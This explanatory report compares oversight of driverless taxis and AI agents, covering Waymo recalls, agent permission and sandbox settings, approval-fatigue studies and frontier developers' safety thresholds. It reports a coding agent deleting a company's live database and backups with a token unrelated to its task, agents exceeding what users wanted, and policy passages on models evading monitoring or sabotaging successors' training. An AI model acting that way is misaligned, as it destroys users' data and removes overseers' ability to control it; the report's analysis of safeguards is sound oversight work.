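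Waymo researchers took part in both studies, though the first relied on public crash reports and the second was a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re. The human crash rates are less certain, because people do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The results also do not transfer to other companies, whose software and operating conditions differ.

Deaths are too rare for the 56.7 million miles in the first study to tell us much about the fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, nearly five times that distance, to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

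Within these limits, the evidence is strongly against the idea that cars with higher automation levels are more dangerous. Waymo's Level 4 taxis caused fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. But almost all the miles were on ordinary streets, and Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025, so this record does not show that the same software is safe in other operating conditions.

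### One fault in thousands of cars

Driving on motorways exposed a fault in Waymo's taxis that their earlier record could not have revealed. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on motorways. NHTSA said that all the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some taxis had driven past ramp-closure signs.

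On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). There was no collision and nobody was hurt. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. From November 11, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections.

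The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit to keep its cars off freeways. The cars are still Level 4 and can still carry passengers on ordinary streets. If a taxi drives at 65 mph on freeways and 25 mph in town, the restriction also cuts its maximum kinetic energy by 85%. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only in California.

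Waymo later filed two more recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Reports differ on how many cars the recalls cover. The Machine Record mentions 3,871, while Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives 4,488 for the closed-lane recall and says cars entered closed lanes 11 times.

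Eleven entries into roadworks are not many for a fleet of this size, and human drivers also make this mistake. Without the distance driven on motorways and a comparable human rate, the number doesn't show that Waymo's cars were worse. Unlike human drivers, cars with the same software may repeat one another's mistakes, as three did on Route 101. This is a mild form of correlated failure, because a car has to meet an unusual closure before the fault matters. A storm or a large road-building programme could expose many cars to such closures on the same day.

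Shared software also makes correction faster, because a company that finds the right fix can install it in every car within days, while retraining thousands of human drivers would take much longer. But the June recall did not end the problem, and a faulty update would reach the whole fleet just as fast. Fleet oversight therefore needs staged updates and a way to withdraw every car from a type of road at once.

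### How many cars per person

Driverless taxis still use human helpers, and the number of cars each can serve depends on the job. SAE distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, so one person can handle only one car. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car sends a request, but the car still drives itself. For example, if a bag is in the road, an assistant can look through the car's cameras and confirm that the bag is safe to drive over.

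Koopman's remote supervisor of ten cars would have a harder job than a remote assistant, because a supervisor has to notice problems the cars have missed. A supervisor who looked at each car in turn for one second would then leave it unwatched for nine seconds, during which a car going 100 km/h would travel 250 metres.

An assistant can serve more cars because most need no help at any given moment. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

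Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. With one assistant for 20 cars, there is a 12% chance at any moment that two or more cars need help and at least one has to wait. A shared team works better at the same ratio. If 50 assistants serve 1,000 cars, about 30 cars need help on average, and the number almost never exceeds 50.

But the requests may not be independent. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 200 of the 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the same 50 assistants have four requests each. At 30 seconds a request, the last cars wait 90 seconds for an assistant, possibly in the middle of a junction.

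On December 20, 2025, a large power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a person. Waymo said that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to congestion. The company suspended its service during the disruption.

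A minimum ratio of assistants to cars would therefore be a crude rule. A regulator would also need to know how often cars request help, how long each response takes, how many cars might request help at once, and whether a waiting car can move out of the way. Even a generous ratio would not have helped when the software failed to recognise a closed lane, because a car does not request help with a problem it has not detected.

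## Permission systems for AI agents

AI agents that work on computers have no standard levels like SAE's for cars. People control them through permission settings, which determine what an agent can reach and when it has to ask for approval. These settings separate autonomy from action space better than SAE's levels do, but they barely cover speed or physical effect.

### From request to log

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent needs to install a missing package from the internet. The agent's language model only produces text, so it cannot install the package itself. It writes a request that names a tool, here the command line, and gives the command to run. The software around the model, called a harness, reads the request and determines how to handle it.

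The harness first checks the request against rules that the user or their employer has set. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can allow a tool, deny it, or require the harness to ask the user. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a ban overrides any permission. The harness enforces these rules regardless of what the model writes.

If no rule allows or blocks a command, the harness may show it to the developer, who approves or rejects it. Under some settings, the harness sends the command to a second AI model for that decision instead.

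An approved command can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the command can reach. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the computer's operating system enforces those limits. By default, the sandbox blocks internet access and lets the agent change files only in the project folder, so the agent would need the developer's permission to go outside the sandbox to install a software package.

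The harness can also keep a log. OpenAI says Codex can record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. When OpenAI's security software flags something unusual, an AI triage agent uses these logs to work out what the user asked for and what Codex did. The harness also returns the result of each command to the model, which then chooses its next step.

Logging is the step people most often skip. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Codex exports logs only if someone turns the feature on.

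### What Codex can touch and when it must ask

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to Codex, describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can access, and can be read-only, limited to the project folder, or unrestricted. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. Under "untrusted", the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it does not ask.

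| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never | Reads files and never asks |
| Project folder | Untrusted | Edits files in the folder, asks before running untrusted commands |
| Project folder | On-request | Works freely in the folder, asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Unrestricted | Never | Does anything the user's account can do and never asks |

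In the first and last rows, the user can watch or interrupt the agent, but it never consults them. This matches the "observer" role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A rule based only on the user's role would treat the two agents alike, even though the first cannot change any files and the last could delete them all.

The settings affect each other. Under the on-request policy, the agent asks for permission when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, so a smaller sandbox leads to more requests. Someone who tightens the sandbox may get so many requests that they stop reading them.

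Codex also takes reversibility into account. It recommends letting the agent edit a folder that is under version control, which stores earlier versions of its files. For other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo a bad edit.

Users can hand approvals to a reviewer agent, which refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user. But the reviewer checks only requests that would have needed approval anyway. OpenAI explains that routine actions inside the sandbox run without review. The sandbox therefore has to be small enough that the user could accept any mistake the agent makes inside it.

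### Claude Code's modes and rules

Claude Code has six permission modes, described in its documentation by Anthropic:

- **Manual** asks before most edits, commands and network connections.
- **Accept edits** lets the agent change files in the working folder without asking.
- **Plan** lets it read and propose changes, but normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.
- **Auto** has a second AI model, the classifier, review actions in the user's place.
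- **Don't ask** refuses anything that would otherwise need a question.
- **Bypass permissions** skips almost all questions and checks.

All of these modes except the fifth, "don't ask", look like steps on one scale of autonomy. An agent in "don't ask" mode never interrupts its user, yet it is among the most restricted, because it can do only what someone approved in advance. A separate sandbox limits what commands can reach once they run. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, which amounts to allowing high autonomy where the action space is small.

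Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and later versions extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. Most file reads, and edits within the working folder, go ahead without review by the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the explanations are withheld because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision.

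By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. These rules are based on consequences and ownership, regardless of how many steps the agent chose for itself before reaching the action.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload the code). It rereads the conversation to find these limits, so one can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

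Other products sort actions by consequence more openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused high-risk tasks. Each tier used a different form of oversight, whereas a single scale might only have added more approvals.

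Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could not easily inspect or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. None of the 21 proposed systems combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

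### Labels on tools

An agent often uses tools that someone else built, so its harness may lack information about what they do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker attach four labels. They indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

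If a tool has no labels, a harness should assume that it makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Harnesses use labels mostly to decide when to ask for confirmation. Codex always asks before using a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool's maker has also labelled it read-only.

But the labels are only hints. A careless or dishonest maker can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so the protocol requires harnesses to treat labels from unknown sources as untrusted. Many makers omit labels, and some harnesses don't apply the cautious defaults. Labels are therefore no substitute for a sandbox, though they can improve decisions about when to ask for permission.

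Labels also describe one tool at a time, but the danger may come from a combination of tools. A tool that searches a user's email is fairly harmless alone. If the same agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages out, a malicious page could trick it into leaking private data. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that no label on a single tool can reveal this risk.

### Speed, copies and physical effect

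Most of these settings govern autonomy or action space.

| Setting | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|
| Codex approval policy | Autonomy |
| Codex sandbox mode | Action space |
| Claude Code permission modes | Autonomy, and in some modes action space |
| Claude Code rules for each tool | Action space and autonomy |
| MCP "read-only" and "outside world" labels | Action space |
| MCP "destructive" label | Reversibility |
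| MCP "safe to repeat" label | Effect of repeated calls |

None of the four MCP labels concerns how often an agent uses a tool. The "safe to repeat" label comes closest, but it only indicates whether repeating the same call has a further effect. OpenAI's guide to approvals and security gives no cap on actions per minute or on the number of agents running at once.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limit counts only blocked actions, so an agent whose actions all pass could take 10,000 of them without triggering it.

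Subscription limits may cap how much an agent does by accident. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers reported hitting usage limits before they finished a task. But these limits apply about equally to reading 1,000 files and deleting 1,000 files, and a customer can often buy more usage.

A useful volume limit would count the files, payments or machines affected as well as the number of commands, since one command can affect thousands of things. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a computing cluster. A limit on commands might have counted that as one, but a classifier flagged it because of how much it would have destroyed.

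When an agent delegates work to other agents, the classifier checks each one's task before it starts, its actions along the way and its work at the end. The classifier reviews each copy individually but does not limit the number of copies. A fault that makes one copy's action look safe would probably make the same action look safe in every copy.

There is no separate label for physical effects. A tool that moves a laboratory robot arm to a given position is not read-only, but its maker could honestly label it non-destructive because it deletes nothing, safe to repeat because repeating the command leaves the arm where it is, and closed to the outside world. Those labels are badly misleading if the arm is carrying a flask of acid. A sandbox that blocks the network might prevent the agent from reaching the arm, but an agent that runs the laboratory needs that connection.

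### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare evidence of how autonomy and risk combine in real use. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant that an error would have no consequences and 10 that it could cause substantial harm. It also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores.

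| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Running automated status checks | 1.1 | 8.0 |

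The chemical work scored more than four times as high for risk as the status checks, but much lower for autonomy. If oversight rose with autonomy alone, the status checks would get more of it. The researchers chose these clusters because they were extreme in either risk or autonomy, so the table does not show how the two relate in general. Across all the clusters, most risk scores were low while autonomy varied widely, and only a few clusters scored high on both.

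The study has no score for speed or volume. Claude judged each call in isolation, so an agent that made one small trade a day could get the same scores as one that made thousands a minute. Each of Knight Capital's four million orders might have looked fairly harmless when judged alone.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The percentages don't show whether people were involved in those 8,000.

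At that share, the 6,000 actions an hour in the earlier example would include 48 irreversible ones, few enough for one reviewer to check. The share could be much higher for an agent whose job is to send emails or control equipment.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude's classifications showed some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps, and because experienced users, who grant more independence, may also attempt harder tasks.

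The researchers studied such users in Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

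Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but not all the interruptions were safety oversight. In Claude's analysis, 32% happened because users supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Users also interrupted when they had enough help to continue alone. The data also cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

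Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

The scores are uncertain because Claude assigned them using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each number, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the customer data. The researchers consider the scores useful for comparing actions, but not precise measurements. In samples they checked by hand, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when no one was, so the 73% is an upper bound.

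Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone really moved the sodium or executed the trades, and it believes many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. Some customers may also have had safeguards that Claude could not see. The sample covers only one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where testing and undoing work is relatively easy. It therefore provides little evidence of how often agents take irreversible actions in fields such as medicine or manufacturing.

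The study's strongest result for regulators is that risk and autonomy can diverge widely in work that people actually give to agents. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they asked developers how much independence they gave agents for 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. In practice, autonomy seems to depend more on who is using the agent than on the task.

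### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for permission too often, people can stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers of AI agents call this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most requests are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read and object when a question seems important enough.

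Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

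The decline is evidence of fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain the whole result, since about 83% of the commands got through even early on. Some testers may not have understood the command or may have treated such requests as a formality from the start. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People protecting their own projects might be more careful.

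Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Testers blocked only six commands that it would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier is usually a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent it reviews.

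Research by others also suggests fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Improvement in the agents is a less likely explanation, because the change tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But reviewers may have learned which kinds of submission they could trust.

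Permission requests can fail to protect users when they are too frequent or poorly explained. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

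In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add more safeguards to compensate. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others did. These are volunteers' own reports, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, but it is worrying that people working on systems with physical reach reported less scrutiny.

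*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second involves more oversight but may be less safe, because the reviewer has too little attention for the few requests that matter. A regulator who required approval for every action of a highly autonomous agent could therefore reduce safety.

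Anthropic argues similarly against such rules. It sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but the independent studies support its point about frequent approvals. Those studies do not show that human review is useless, and Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. Review is more likely to work if the requests are rare and explain what is at stake.

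### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent erased the database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company's cloud host.

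According to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an AI agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Instead of asking for help, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour crisis for PocketOS and its customers.

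Requiring approval might have caught the mistake. Railway carried out the request without a confirmation step, according to an account on bubbles.town. A person told that the volume held live customer data and its backups would have had a good reason to refuse, but might not have if shown only a command and the volume's code name. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved clearly dangerous commands.

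Restricted access would have been more reliable. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. If it had worked only for web addresses, or only in the staging environment, Railway would have refused the deletion regardless of how the agent reasoned or whether anyone was watching. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would also have prevented the deletion, though the agent may have needed that connection for its work.

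Separate backups would have limited the damage, though they would not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. With hourly copies in an account the agent could not reach, PocketOS would have lost at most about an hour of data. Backups help only with lost or damaged data, so they would not have helped if the agent had published the customers' records.

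Watching the agent would probably have been useless, since a person would have had nine seconds to notice, understand and respond to the problem. A limit on the number of actions would not have helped either, because one request did all the damage. Autonomy mattered because the agent chose the deletion itself, but the same choice would have been harmless if its token had carried narrower permissions.

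Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also expanded its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to reverse a mistake like this one.

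## Safety policies of frontier AI developers

Permission settings control one agent at a time. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have safety policies that cover a whole model, whatever tools customers later connect to it. These policies depend mostly on what a model can do. They all include autonomy, speed and physical reach, but usually as part of a test for something else.

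### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer imagines how a model could cause a disaster and works out what ability the model would need. The developer tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or the tests cannot rule it out, the developer applies stronger safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 8, 2026. It sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For models above that threshold, Anthropic runs software that blocks dangerous requests, exempts only trusted users, and pays outsiders to find ways around the blocks. It also protects the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy them.

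In the formula for expected harm, this threshold mainly concerns h, the harm from each failure that gets through. The harm would be physical even though the model only produces text, so the threshold covers a kind of indirect physical reach. The threshold does not depend on how many steps the model chooses for itself or how many requests it handles per hour.

A developer can apply a capability threshold before release, when it does not yet know how customers will use the model. The disadvantage is that the same threshold applies whether the model runs in a sealed test environment or in a chemical laboratory, where it could do far more damage.

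### Anthropic's abandoned ladder

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used something close to a single scale, sorting models into numbered AI Safety Levels. One trigger for stronger safeguards was autonomy, specifically a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help.

In October 2024 Anthropic reduced its autonomy trigger to a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer raised the safeguards automatically. It had concluded that the level of autonomy it first considered did not require the next set of protections. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

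Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further and stopped prescribing a list of controls for each future level. For each threshold, the policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a particular kind of catastrophe. This argument resembles the safety case for a driverless car and has the same weakness, because the developer writes it.

Anthropic's experience is evidence against a single scale for oversight, because the company moved away from one it had already built and publicised, and so had good reason to keep. But flexible rules are also convenient for the company that has to follow them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the risk reports that the new version requires, but noted that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worried that other developers would use the change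 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Autonomy joined with access

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to assessing the factors separately. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these properties must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

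The research agent in its sealed test environment has far more than moderate autonomy, but it falls below the threshold because it has no access to sensitive assets and nobody relies on it. A fixed backup script with access to all of a company's servers also falls below the threshold, because it pursues no goals of its own. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for models that AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a model could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

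The threshold requires only moderate autonomy, so whether a capable model meets it will often depend on access and reliance. Developers can change both. For example, a company could stop a model from editing training code without making the model less capable. The recommended safeguards include such restrictions, code review, monitoring, and tests for a tendency to deceive.

The threshold has no numbers, so two assessors could disagree about whether access is "extensive". It also omits speed and volume. A thousand copies of a model, each making a small change to the training data, might do damage that one copy could not, but an assessor would have to count this under reliance or the plausibility of sabotage.

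Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from the company's current models is low. It discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because reviewing a model's work afterwards helps only with harm that people can still undo.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version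 also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument based on limited ability has to be made again for each stronger model, and eventually it will fail. The argument will then have to depend on monitoring and access controls, which METR trusted less. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

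Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1 of April 2026, assesses misalignment risk by what a model is able to do. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second if the company still cannot rule this out even by monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning.

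The two levels therefore differ in whether one form of oversight still works, which is part of s, the chance of stopping an error, in the formula for expected harm. DeepMind's definitions don't depend on whether anyone relies on the model or has given it access to anything, so a devious enough model in a sealed environment could reach DeepMind's levels while staying below Anthropic's threshold. DeepMind's approach may be safer if the model could also find a way out of the environment. Anthropic's is more useful for deciding which uses of the same model need more control.

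### Thresholds for the pace of research

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for the speed of AI research. If AI models do most of the work of improving AI, dangerous new abilities could appear faster than people can test for them or prepare defences.

The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and the automation of research is a plausible and substantial cause.

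Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would require achieving that gain in one year.

Faster research alone may not compress two years of AI progress into one. Suppose algorithms and computing power each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve ninefold in a year while computing power still grows threefold. The combined gain is 27-fold, equivalent to a year and a half of normal progress. Two years of normal progress is an 81-fold gain, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal pace.

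Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to progress in AI's overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress at its earlier rate, even if progress would have fallen to half that rate without them. Anthropic wants to detect research that keeps accelerating, and it acknowledges that a workable definition of this has been difficult to write.

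Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also have thresholds for the pace of AI research. The table uses DeepMind's definition from September 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025.

| Developer | Pace that meets the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster | Historical rates |
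| OpenAI | Five times as fast, for several months | Progress in 2024 |

OpenAI's figure applies to its highest level, Critical, and measures how long a new generation of models takes to arrive. The three companies use different baselines and measures of progress, so one could meet its threshold well before another even if their research were speeding up equally.

Research pace differs from the speed and volume of a system's actions. Thousands of agents could double the pace of research over several months without any of them acting especially fast. But faster research has a similar effect on oversight, because it leaves people less time to respond. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its example, six months would normally bring a threefold gain but would bring a ninefold gain at double the pace, so each report would go out of date much sooner.

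Anthropic's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to check the logs for security threats and other problems. The policy also requires a risk report on some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Deploying such a model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is enough to require one.

### A threshold met by a company

The pace of research is a property of a whole company, which makes it awkward to assess one model at a time. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Zinner quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model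 had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has, readers could disagree about whether the policy requires the review.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low at that time. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid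 helping other developers move faster. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It does promise to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

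Anthropic can also pause at any other time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause protects the public only while the company chooses to maintain it.

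Anthropic may soon have a separate policy on the pace of its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that an October 19 roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate question from the safeguards on particular models.

Anthropic mostly defers the question of physical reach in its research threshold. It names AI, energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For now it tests only for AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and finds their abilities easier to assess. Even if it tested for robotics research, the threshold would apply only to a model that sped up that research. A model that operated thousands of existing robots without advancing the technology would not meet it, however much damage those robots could do.

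### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It places long-range autonomy in a separate list of research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

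In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are separate from measures to stop customers from misusing the model.

According to the Midas Project, a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguards. The group's accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

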